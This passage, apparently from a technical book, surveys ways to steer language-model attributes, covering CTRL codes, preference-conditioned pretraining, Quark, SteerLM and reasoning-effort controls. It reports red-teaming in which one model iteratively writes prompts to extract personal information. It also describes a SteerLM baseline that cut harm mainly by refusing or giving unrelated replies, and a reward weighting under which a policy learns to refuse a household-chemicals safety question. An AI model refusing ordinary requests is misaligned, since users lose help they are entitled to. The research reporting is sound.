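The next option is to label some text and continue training with a new code. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) did this with CTRL in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*. They wanted to generate one-sentence arguments about eight controversial topics and control each argument's stance and the aspect of the topic it addresses. For example, the code "nuclear energy CON cancer" should produce an argument that nuclear power causes cancer.

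They prepared the training text in several steps:

1. They searched a web crawl for up to 1.5 million documents per topic, and did the same with Reddit comments for a second model.
2. An existing classifier sorted the sentences into arguments for, arguments against and everything else.
3. A network that they had trained for the purpose marked the aspect of each argument.
4. They joined all arguments with the same topic, stance and aspect into one document and put the code in front of every 256-token sequence.

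This gave at most 100,000 arguments per topic and stance, or 1.6 million in all. Fine-tuning took about five days on a single V100 GPU. At $4 an hour, that costs less than $500, compared with roughly $86,000 for CTRL's pretraining.

Labeling the data took more work than training the network. To build the network for aspects, the researchers had eight crowd workers annotate each of 5,032 arguments, about 40,000 judgments in total. In a first attempt, two experts had marked aspects freely, and their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The crowd workers instead chose from a list of suggested phrases, and their agreement with experts was 0.67. Formality would be easier because classifiers for it already exist.

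The requested aspect or a synonym appeared in 79% of the arguments from the Reddit model and 74% of those from the web model. For a model trained without aspect codes, the figure was 8%. This comparison overstates the effect of the codes because that model was also trained on different data. Its training arguments were a random sample in which 79% of the aspects occurred only once, so it had little chance to learn them. The stance results should also be read with some caution, since the classifier that graded the output had also labelled the training text. It classified about 15% of the sentences as containing no argument.

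The models tended to treat the code as the beginning of a sentence, which made the first argument very short. Adding a full stop or colon after the code fixed this small problem, which would probably also come up with "Style: formal".

A code's topic, stance and aspects can vary independently. To answer an argument against nuclear power, Schiller and colleagues kept its topic and aspects but changed CON to PRO, and the model then argued that the waste is manageable. They tested only the new codes, so anyone who still needs the old ones, such as Horror or Reviews, should mix some of the original labelled text into the fine-tuning and check those codes afterwards.

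### What a late start costs

A code added late may work less well than one present from the start. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens and put a code for "good" or "bad" before almost every sentence or line. They assigned the codes using automatic scores for toxicity, personal information or the layout of Python programs. Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents. With codes throughout training, the average toxicity score of the output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a standard model.

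The researchers then trained other models in the ordinary way and introduced the codes only for the last half or last tenth of training.

| When the codes were present | Personal details per character | Roughly one in every |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| Last half | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| Last tenth | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

(The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last row, but its set-up describes about 300 million.)

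The models that got their codes early also saw more labelled text, so this doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The aim was also to suppress something the standard model had already learned to write. A model that learns a formal code doesn't have to unlearn informal prose, so a late start may matter less for style.

Adding new tokens to the vocabulary temporarily makes a language model worse. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and a new token's embedding has had no training. Korbak and colleagues started the two new embeddings at the average of all the others, plus a little noise. Even so, the model's control and general quality dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. If an argument has 30 tokens, a single pass over the 1.6 million arguments in the CTRL experiment covers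 only 48 million tokens, so training on that much data could end before the model had recovered.

The argument codes may have avoided the problem because they consist of ordinary words that CTRL had already been trained on. Neither paper compares the two kinds of code, but it seems safer to use existing words, such as "Style: formal", than to invent a token.

Pretraining again is a last resort for when the model can't write the desired text at all, or when a code added after the original pretraining turns out to be too weak. It doesn't require labelling all the text. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that reduced toxicity by adding codes to only a fraction of the pretraining text.

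### A new run for every style

To add formality with human raters, the team first has to define it, for example by deciding whether a story is formal if the narrator avoids contractions but a character says "ain't". The team then writes new instructions, collects about 5,000 new comparisons, trains a new reward model and runs PPO again. It stores the resulting model in addition to the cheerful one.

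The team can reuse its software and vetted raters, and it can show the raters the same excerpts with the same four continuations from the reference model. It can't reuse their old answers, because each one records only which continuation was the happiest.

A rare attribute makes the comparisons less informative. If 5% of the reference model's continuations are formal, the chance that a set of four includes at least one formal text is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In the other 81% of comparisons, raters would have to pick the least casual of four casual texts. Fine-tuning the reference model on some formal prose first would help.

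With reinforcement learning, even the opposite of an existing attribute needs its own training run, whereas a CTRL user who wants a negative review only changes 5.0 to 1.0. Reversing the sign of the cheerful GPT-2's reward and running PPO again would save the cost of raters, but the policy might then write sexually explicit text, as OpenAI's overnight bug showed. Even without the rule that caused this, the reward model would be a poor guide to sadness. Raters prefer a cheerful continuation to either a neutral or a tragic one, so their choices contain little information about which of those two is sadder.

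### Why two tuned models don't make one

The publisher now has a cheerful model and a formal model, and the editor asks for a story that is both cheerful and formal. Suppose that the reference model writes cheerfully 20% of the time and formally 20% of the time, independently, and that tuning raised each model's target attribute to 90% and left the other at 20%.

| | Both | Only cheerful | Only formal | Neither |
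|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4% | 16% | 16% | 64% |
| Cheerful model | 18% | 72% | 2% | 8% |
| Formal model | 18% | 2% | 72% | 8% |
| Average of the two tuned models | 18% | 37% | 37% | 8% |
| Product of the two, divided by the reference | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

Averaging the two models' probabilities doesn't help, because the resulting model writes like one or the other. The last row gives what the editor wants. It follows from the formula for the ideal policy, in which each reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor. Multiplying the two policies includes the reference model's probabilities twice, so we have to divide by them once.

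For real text, nobody can compute this product over all continuations. A program could apply it one token at a time, but that only approximates the product over whole texts, and three models have to run for every token. The product also works badly if the policies have narrowed. If the cheerful model almost always writes that the constable grins, and the formal model almost never uses the word "grin", the product gives low probability to nearly everything either model is likely to write.

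Another option is to merge the two models' parameters, since both models started from the same weights. The merged model may be a usable compromise, but it was not itself trained, so it has to be tested for every pair of styles.

The reward models are easier to combine than the policies. The team can add the two rewards and run PPO once more, without new comparisons. This gives a third model to store, and three attributes would already need seven models to cover every combination. (A policy that takes the weights of the rewards as input avoids this.)

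### The break-even point

If adding a code did require pretraining CTRL again, it would take as much computation as about 600 reinforcement-learning runs. The same money would pay for far fewer than 600 tuned styles, because those runs would also need three million comparisons from human raters. With the raters included, one style costs between $1,240 and $2,340, of which PPO accounts for only $140.

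| Starting point | Cost of codes | Cost of tuned styles | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 exists, CTRL has to be pretrained | $86,000 | $1,240–2,340 each | 37–69 styles, or 185,000–345,000 comparisons |
| Neither model exists | $86,000 | $21,500 once, then $1,240–2,340 each | 28–52 styles, or 140,000–260,000 comparisons |
| Both methods fine-tune the same model with the same raters | $1,150–2,250 each | $1,240–2,340 each | None, since codes cost about $90 less each time |

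The second row assumes that pretraining the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 cost half as much as Karpathy's estimate for the largest version.

At 2019 prices, repeating pretraining to add one attribute is too expensive. But CTRL's original run averaged about $1,700 for each of its 50 domain codes, which is in the same range as tuning one style. That was a reasonable price for a team that wanted most of those codes, but a team that only wants formality would also be paying for codes it can't use, such as r/legaladvice.

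Once a base model exists, the choice of training method hardly affects the cost, because nearly all the money goes to raters and both methods can learn from the same judgments. If a good formality classifier is available, control codes can be trained without raters, but so can PPO, by using the classifier as its reward. Readers may like the result less, as raters did with the review classifier.

The first row is also out of date for small models. Karpathy can now match GPT-2 for $73, so pretraining a small model with a new set of codes costs less than paying raters for a single style. Repeating pretraining for the much larger models that people use today is still far too expensive.

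### Codes that nobody has to choose in advance

Castillo and colleagues meant their 844 content codes to be broad enough for almost any request, so that a new attribute wouldn't require pretraining again. Each code stands for a group of sparse autoencoder features, usually about five, and together the groups cover 7,208 features. The researchers looked for the set of groups that best covered the training text with no more than 100 codes active in a segment. This removed generic codes that would have been active nearly everywhere.

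A user of the resulting model, Mancelle-3B, can ask for a new attribute in one sentence, such as "formal prose without slang or contractions". A small text-embedding model compares the sentence with the description of each code and scores the code from −1 to 1. A second network, trained once on other concepts, corrects these scores. The program then shifts the codes that Mancelle-3B predicts for each segment toward the corrected scores.

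The correction brought the scores closer to ones computed from example texts, raising their cosine similarity (where 1 is a perfect match) from 0.03 to 0.41. It made less difference to the output, where steering strength rose from 1.10 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The table compares this with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The last column, measured on half of the 100 concepts, gives the share of the concept score that remained when other text in the prompt worked against the concept.

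| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, scores from 144 example texts | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, one sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Pythia, plain prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 76% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow such prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on SteerLM-style lists | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 73% |
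| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plain prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, plain prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 | 19% |

SteerLM is a 2023 method that puts attributes with numerical levels in the prompt. Here, Pythia was fine-tuned on lists of up to four of Mancelle's codes, each with a level from 0 to 10. The lists then steered Pythia about as strongly as one sentence steered Mancelle, so a model doesn't need special pretraining to respond to codes like these.

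The stronger case for the pretraining is that the steering lasts. In a harsher test, Mancelle kept at least 81% of its concept score, while the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept between 33% and 42%. This matters more to a company whose users write part of the prompt than to an editor working alone on a story, who has little need for it.

The evidence for formality is indirect because the test concepts are mostly subjects, such as terms for connections in electrical circuits, and a style may be harder to build from codes for content. The strength setting also has an uneven effect. With one-sentence steering, the concept score rises only from 0.28 to 0.38 over the first half of the range and reaches 1.14 by the end, which makes it hard to set a level such as "slightly formal". The scores are rough, since human annotators gave exactly the same concept score as the language model only 60%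 of the time, though they agreed with each other no more often.

Besides the expense of labelling, the method may reduce general ability. Mancelle-3B averaged 0.317 on general tests after correcting for guesses, slightly below Pythia's 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated passes over a small data set, but results from their smaller models make that explanation less convincing. A 400-million-parameter Mancelle averaged 0.154, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same documents for the same number of steps, averaged 0.221. The small Mancelle used an earlier version of the codes, so its loss may not be typical, but a team should measure the loss before adopting the method.

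Preference training can also prepare a model for attributes chosen later. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) used pooled preferences about many concepts to train one small adapter per model. The model receives the concept along with the instruction, and the adapter is not retrained for new concepts. On concepts left out of training, the adapter raised the concept score of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.63 with prompting to 1.65. Qwen3-4B already responded well to prompts and gained less, from 1.40 to 1.58, and it followed instructions slightly less well. In a test of personality traits, the adapters performed about as well as the best existing method. The training data came from the same benchmark family as the concept test, which probably improved the results on that test.

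### When a prompt is enough

Anyone who wants a single familiar attribute from a current instruction-following model should first ask for it in the prompt. A request for formal prose, for example, is easy to add or remove, and it avoids the trouble of getting research software to work. Lorandi and Belz looked for systems that control sentiment, topic or keywords and found 44 suitable papers, but only 10 came with both code and a trained model.

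How well prompting works depends on the model's earlier training. In the experiments with Mancelle, a prompt raised the concept score of Pythia, which had received basic instruction tuning, only from about 0.28 to 0.45, but it raised the scores of the more heavily trained Qwen and SmolLM models to about 1.2. In 2019, GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, so control codes and rater-based training met a need that many users can now meet with a prompt.

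According to *From Instruction to Output* (2026), prompts work well for formality or tone alone, but a prompt that sets formality, sentiment and persona together often produces text that favors one at the expense of the others. For example, a request for a cheerful, formal story told by a tired constable might produce one that is formal but not very cheerful. Prompts are also unreliable for setting an attribute to a precise level, at least in the small models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Some attributes are also hard to put into words. An editor may recognize the house style but be unable to describe it, and would then find it easier to compare samples than to write a prompt.

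Before paying for training, a team can check what its prompts can reach. Cheng and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples this takes:

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

Here N is the number of levels, p is the smallest share of the output that counts as reaching a level, and δ is the accepted risk of missing one. With ten levels of formality and 5% for both p and δ, the formula gives 104 samples. The team would take the opening of Pearl's story, vary the request at random, generate 104 continuations and score each with a formality classifier. If a level never appears, the team can be 95% confident that these prompts reach it less than 5% of the time. The result applies only to that opening, so the team should repeat the test with other openings.

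## Combining control codes with learned rewards

Control codes let the user choose a setting for an attribute, and a learned reward can score text for attributes that no data source has labeled. Researchers have combined these advantages in two ways. In the first, a reward model assigns control codes to text, and the language model learns them by next-token prediction. Hu and colleagues used this method, which took 65 GPU-hours, compared with 730 for PPO. In the second, the prompt includes the user's setting during reinforcement learning, and the reward for an answer depends on that setting.

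### Good and bad sentences in pretraining

The simplest version of the first approach is a 2023 pretraining experiment by Korbak and colleagues that uses two codes, "good" and "bad". A sentence or line gets the good code if its automatic score passes a threshold. After pretraining, the program puts the good code at the start of the text. For ordinary prose, it also blocks both codes from the output so that the model can't switch to "bad" halfway through.

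The thresholds were strict. The toxicity threshold was 0.00056, apparently on the classifier's probability, so a sentence with a 0.1% chance of being toxic would count as bad. For personal information, a single detected email address was enough. The researchers left about 1% of sentences without a code, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

The bad sentences stay in the training data, so the model can still learn grammar and facts from them. To test whether this helps, the team compared control codes with four other ways of using the same scores, including removing low-scoring documents. Codes were the only method that gave one of the best trade-offs between clean output and general ability on all three tasks. Removing documents also reduced unwanted text, and worked better than codes for Python style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the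 tasks. Models trained with control codes matched ordinary ones on tests of language understanding, but they were worse at writing working programs and their prose used a less varied vocabulary.

Codes added in fine-tuning also held up less well under attack than codes present from the start. The researchers had another language model write prompts meant to draw out personal information, building each round on the most successful prompts so far. The model with codes throughout pretraining took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one, but its score was still rising then.

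The paper has no comparison with PPO. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because supervised fine-tuning did better. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, since how well it works depends heavily on how it is tuned.

### Quark: bands of the model's own samples

A pretraining code can only call up the kinds of text that the training data contains. Quark, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead labels text that the model has just written. The name stands for "quantized reward konditioning", and the method repeats four steps:

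1. The model writes a continuation for each training prompt, and a reward function scores it.
2. The program adds the continuations to a pool, sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into five equal bands. Each band has its own code.
3. The model trains on continuations from all five bands, with the band's code in front of the prompt.
4. The model writes new continuations under the code for the top band, and the cycle starts again.

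For a continuation y from band k, training maximizes

ln π(y | x, cₖ) − β · Σₜ KLₜ(ρ, π)

where cₖ is the band's code and KLₜ compares the two models' predictions for token t. The first term is next-token prediction. The second is a KL penalty with the reference model's probabilities first, the reverse of the order in PPO's penalty. The reward itself doesn't appear in the formula, because it only determines which band a continuation belongs to.

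Repeating the cycle lets Quark move further from the reference model than a single round of conditioning would allow. A model that perfectly reproduced the top fifth of the reference model's text would be ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from the reference model. If it then learned the top fifth of its *own* text, it would be ln 25, or 3.22 nats, away. In Pearl's story, the top band might at first contain polite constables, and a few rounds later constables who beam. Quark moves more slowly than this calculation suggests because the older continuations stay in the pool.

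The main experiment used prompts that tend to lead GPT-2 to produce toxic text. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, supplied the reward for both Quark and PPO and also scored their outputs in the test.

| Model | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| GPT-2 with PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
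| GPT-2 with Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark's lead over PPO is small. On these prompts, human judges found each method's text the less toxic of the two in 12% of pairs. On prompts for stories, which neither method had trained on, they found Quark's text less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO's in 8%. In the sentiment test, 47% of Quark's continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 43% of PPO's. Quark is also more practical because it needs no value function and has fewer settings to tune.

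Lu and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of Quark | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Trains only on the top band | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| Writes new text under random codes | 0.286 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| Writes new text with the original model | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
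| Has no codes and trains on the top band | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

Training only on the best text lowered toxicity further but made the output less fluent and much more repetitive. The researchers suspect overfitting to a small set of continuations. The lower bands therefore seem useful even though no one will request text from them. The third and fourth rows show that much of the improvement comes from generating new text under the top code.

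### Ordinary words as codes

Quark's codes are new tokens with no meaning before training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) kept Quark's procedure but named the five bands in plain English, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The average toxicity of the worst continuation fell from 0.148 to 0.082. This supports the advice to build codes from words the model already knows.

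The paper also reports 62% less toxicity than PPO, but that figure is probably too high. Google updates its toxicity scorer, and when the team rescored Quark's output, its toxicity score dropped from 0.196 to 0.148. The PPO score is still from 2022, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in the scorer.

The team also tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model and a reward model trained on human comparisons. Average rewards were higher for Quark (3.52) and the version with word codes (3.58) than for PPO (3.38). Yet GPT-4 chose Quark's summaries over PPO's only 36% of the time, and its choices were evenly split between the word-code version and PPO. PPO's summaries were around 40% longer, which may have helped them, since GPT-4 tends to choose longer text.

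Abadal Lloret and colleagues describe this as matching PPO with about 20% of the training data. That percentage is based only on the number of prompts, 19,000 compared with 116,000. The program wrote 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on ten of them, so it wrote almost two million summaries over ten rounds.

Quark worked on summaries only when each prompt's summaries were sorted separately instead of in one pool. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a reward model trained on comparisons may score every wedding scene above every funeral scene. Sorting the whole pool would then put the weddings in the top band, and the code would come to mean "wedding" instead of "cheerful". Sorting by prompt avoids this, but the top code then means "among the most cheerful continuations of this scene" rather than a fixed level of cheerfulness.

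### SteerLM: several ratings at once

In 2023, Yi Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced SteerLM, which uses numerical levels for several attributes. Later that year, in *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained it on ratings collected for the purpose. About 200 people rated 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because they rated each response separately, the work grew in proportion to the number of responses, whereas comparing every pair would have made it grow with the square of that number.

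A 13-billion-parameter model learned to predict the ratings and then labelled a larger set of existing conversations. The team trained Llama 2 70B on those conversations by next-token prediction, with the predicted ratings in its input. The original recipe ends with another round of training on the model's own best responses, but the team skipped that round because it helped very little. The user asks for a 4 on all five attributes to get a good answer.

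The main test was MT Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10.

| Method | Human judgments used | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 6.29 |
| SteerLM | HelpSteer and Open Assistant ratings | 7.54 |
| SteerLM without HelpSteer's attributes | Open Assistant ratings | 6.90 |
| Direct preference optimization | Open Assistant | 6.98 |
| PPO | HH-RLHF comparisons | 7.21 |

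(Open Assistant and HH-RLHF are public collections of conversations with human ratings or comparisons.)

SteerLM scored higher than PPO with a fifth of the compute, and 12 volunteers who ranked the answers preferred SteerLM's in 63% of pairs. But the two methods learned from different human judgments. Without HelpSteer's attributes, SteerLM scored slightly below direct preference optimization on Open Assistant and well below PPO. HelpSteer's ratings may therefore explain more of the improvement than the control codes do.

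Users could control some attributes better than others. Raising verbosity from its lowest setting to its highest increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. The same change in complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1, but it did change the model's answer about gravity from planets and tides to the curvature of spacetime.

Rating the attributes separately helps avoid confounding them. People often prefer longer answers, so a reward model trained on overall preference may learn to reward length. If each response has a separate verbosity score, the language model can learn what makes a short answer helpful.

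### SteerLM 2.0

Next-token training doesn't check whether a model's output gets the ratings that the user requested. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, added such a check. If a is the requested set of ratings, the revised method aims for

P(y | x, a) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

where P(y | x) comes from a model fine-tuned without codes and P(a | x, y) from the reward model. This is the same target that penalized reinforcement learning has at β = 1 with a log-probability as its reward.

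The program samples ten responses from the first SteerLM model, Q′, and gives each a weight:

wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | x, a)

Suppose there are only two responses, and Q′ gives each a probability of 0.02. The model without codes gives the first a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.01. The first has a 10% chance of having the requested ratings, and the second has a 60% chance. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.3, or 25% and 75% of the total. The new model gives both responses an equal share at the start of training, so training makes the second more likely and the first less likely. Next-token training on the same two responses would have pushed toward making both more likely.

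The comparison with PPO was fairer this time because every method used Llama 3 70B, and all except plain fine-tuning used the same reward model.

| Method | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 32.9 | 0.603 |
| Repeated direct preference optimization | 8.09 | 29.2 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 0.563 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0, after two rounds | 8.28 | 29.9 | 0.591 |

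No method did best on every test. SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT Bench, where a prompt often contains several requirements. PPO did best on AlpacaEval, which has simpler requests and corrects for length, while direct preference optimization produced the most truthful answers. The team also used MT Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep, so those scores are probably a little too high.

The tests used one fixed setting, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The model gave good answers at that setting, but the tests don't show whether it follows other settings better than the first SteerLM did, which was the purpose of the revision.

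### A SteerLM that drifted

Abadal Lloret and colleagues also built their own version of SteerLM as a baseline for dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and codes such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". Over 20 rounds of training, the perplexity of its output became very large. The model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or giving an unrelated reply. When someone asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, the model repeatedly generated the claim that the sister "is not actually a person who is living in the world".

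This baseline differed from the original in ways that could matter. The original trains once on existing human conversations, with at most one further round on its own output. The baseline trained on its own output in every round and had no KL penalty, so its errors could build up. It also used GPT-3.5 in place of the model trained on human ratings.

These differences can't be the full explanation, because a second model went through the same procedure, with the same judge and no KL penalty, and stayed close to its starting point. Its control codes were phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful" instead of numbers. The format of the code may therefore have caused the drift, though one comparison is not enough to be sure. High perplexity isn't always a bad sign, since the replies that people had preferred in the original data had a perplexity of about 190. Anyone who repeats this kind of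 training should keep a KL penalty and read samples from each round.

### One policy with a setting in its prompt

The second combination keeps reinforcement learning but makes the reward depend on the user's setting. For each training prompt x, the program picks a setting b, writes it into the prompt, samples answers from π(y | x, b) and scores them with a reward r(x, y, b). With a KL penalty, the ideal policy has the same formula as for a single tuned style, but each value of b gives a different target. One network can represent all of these targets because b is part of its input. The model ignores the setting at first, but learns to use it because the same behavior gets a higher reward at one setting than at another. The settings also share parameters, so the policy can often handle values between the ones it trained on.

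### Effort as a share of the usual length

Recent work applies this approach to how long a reasoning model thinks before it answers. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, added a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort" to math problems. For each problem and effort level r, between 0.2 and 1, the model writes 16 answers, and the reward is

R = 1 if the answer is correct and shorter than 2.5 · r · m, and 0 otherwise

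where m is the average length of the correct answers among those 16. If m is 1,000 tokens, the limit is 500 tokens at 20% effort and 2,500 at 100%. A correct answer of 900 tokens therefore earns nothing at the lower setting and full reward at the higher one.

The limit adapts to the problem, since a hard problem has a larger m. At 20% effort, an answer has to be less than half as long as the average correct answer at that setting. The limit also tightens during training, because the average drops as short answers become more common. However, if all the correct answers have about the same length, none of them earns a reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

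After training, the models needed 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy on math tests. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model solved a problem about bags of gold coins in 224 tokens at 50% effort and in 1,183 at 100%. On a harder problem about coloring an octagon, it used 3,503 tokens at 50% effort, wrote that it wasn't sure, and gave the wrong answer.

The researchers also tried a fixed penalty per token. The prompt offered 1 to 5 points for a correct answer, and they divided the penalty by that number. With a penalty of 0.0001, changing the points had no effect on length. With a penalty of 0.001, it did, but the average answer fell below 2,000 tokens on every test. At that rate, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens to a one-point question gets a total reward of zero. A penalty relative to the usual length avoids having to search for a value between the two.

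Higher effort settings also generally gave longer and more accurate answers outside mathematics. But the model was less accurate than before training on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of general and scientific knowledge. Training only on math may have taught it to cut reasoning that other subjects need.

### DeepSeek's effort value

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a similar control in a commercial model, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The prompt states an effort b from 1 to 100, and a penalty for length reduces the reward for the answer:

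penalty = min( C, k(b) · ℓ/L )

k(b) = k₀ · exp( −(b − b_min)/τ )

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and C is the largest penalty allowed. The factor k equals k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort used in training, and shrinks as effort rises. The constant τ determines how fast k shrinks.

A made-up example shows how this changes the value of the same answer. Suppose k₀ = 0.4, b_min = 25, τ = 25, L = 10,000 and C = 0.5, and a correct answer earns 1 before the penalty. Then k is 0.4 at effort 25 and about 0.02 at effort 100. The model writes four answers to one problem, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the four.

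| Answer | Reward at effort 25 | Advantage at effort 25 | Reward at effort 100 | Advantage at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.16 | −0.67 | −0.01 | −0.75 |

At effort 100, training raises the likelihood of the long answer almost as strongly as it raises that of the short ones. At effort 25, it barely changes the likelihood of the long answer. But if the problem is hard and all three short answers are wrong, the long answer has an advantage of 0.51 even at effort 25, so the policy can still learn to think for a long time when nothing shorter works.

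DeepSeek compares answers only with others at the same effort. If the program averaged over all efforts, low-effort answers would look worse because their penalty is larger. The cap C also means that, at effort 25 in the example, every token after the first 12,500 adds no further penalty.

The exponential in k(b) is there to make the setting behave evenly. If each additional token helps less than the one before, and this benefit also shrinks exponentially, then the ideal length grows in a straight line with effort:

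ideal length ≈ constant + (s/τ) · (b − b_min)

where s is the number of tokens over which the benefit of further thinking falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. With s = 3,000 and τ = 25, every 25 points of effort would add 3,000 tokens. DeepSeek presents this as a rough motivation, and real lengths can deviate from it.

Raising effort from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on eight reasoning tests. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard math problems, the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25% to 66%. The GPQA score rose by only 1.3 points. In coding tasks with tools, each increase in effort produced more text, but accuracy sometimes stayed flat or fell. The public service, which launched in September 2026, offers three effort levels, low (50), high (75) and max (100).

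### Weights for several goals

The setting can also be a list of weights for several goals, as in Lee, Cho and Park's model. The usual way to turn such weights into one reward is to add up the separate rewards:

r(x, y, w) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y)

Suppose someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A refusal scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. If harmlessness has a weight of 80% and helpfulness 20%, the refusal gets a combined reward of 0.74 and the full answer 0.42. With the weights reversed, the refusal gets 0.26 and the full answer 0.78. A policy that trains on both settings learns to refuse under the first and answer under the second.

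Yang and colleagues' Rewards-in-Context also lets the user balance several goals, but it uses the first combination, with reward values in the prompt instead of weights. Reward values describe the text the user wants, and the user can ask for values that no text has, such as maximum harmlessness together with maximum helpfulness. Weights describe only how to trade one goal for another, so every choice of weights has a best answer.

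### What the user can set

Reward-scored codes and setting-dependent rewards both produce a single model with a setting that the user can change for each request. Reward-scored codes keep the simplicity of next-token training, but a reward model has to score all the training text, whereas CTRL's labels come with the text. The results also depend on what text is available. Quark gets better text by generating it with the model during training, which brings back some of the computation of reinforcement learning. A setting-dependent reward takes more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy has to be trained at many settings.

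A model with codes for bad text can produce it on request. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the codes for the worst bands before releasing a Quark model, which is easy because those tokens have no other use. A company can't delete the words "very toxic" from a model that uses plain English as its codes, so it would have to filter prompts instead.

Neither combination lets users choose a new attribute after training. DeepSeek's users can set effort to 60, for example, but can't set formality. Adding an attribute requires a new reward and more training, unless the developer has prepared a broad set of codes in advance, as Castillo and colleagues did.

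### Why effort is an easy case

A program can count tokens exactly and check a math answer against the solution, so the rewards for effort contain very little noise. The success of these controls is therefore weak evidence that similar controls would work for attributes that only people can judge. Training a policy to write Pearl's story at a formality of 60 requires a reward that measures how far each continuation is from 60. Comparisons don't provide such a scale, and *HelpSteer2* also gives this as a reason to have people rate each response.

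Ratings provide a scale, but people often disagree about style. In the same project, at least three people rated each response, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the ratings as unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement in the remaining data was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity and 0.55 for verbosity, even though verbosity is close to something a program could count. A formality setting would need clearer rating instructions or more raters per text before a policy could learn the difference between a formality of 50 and 60.
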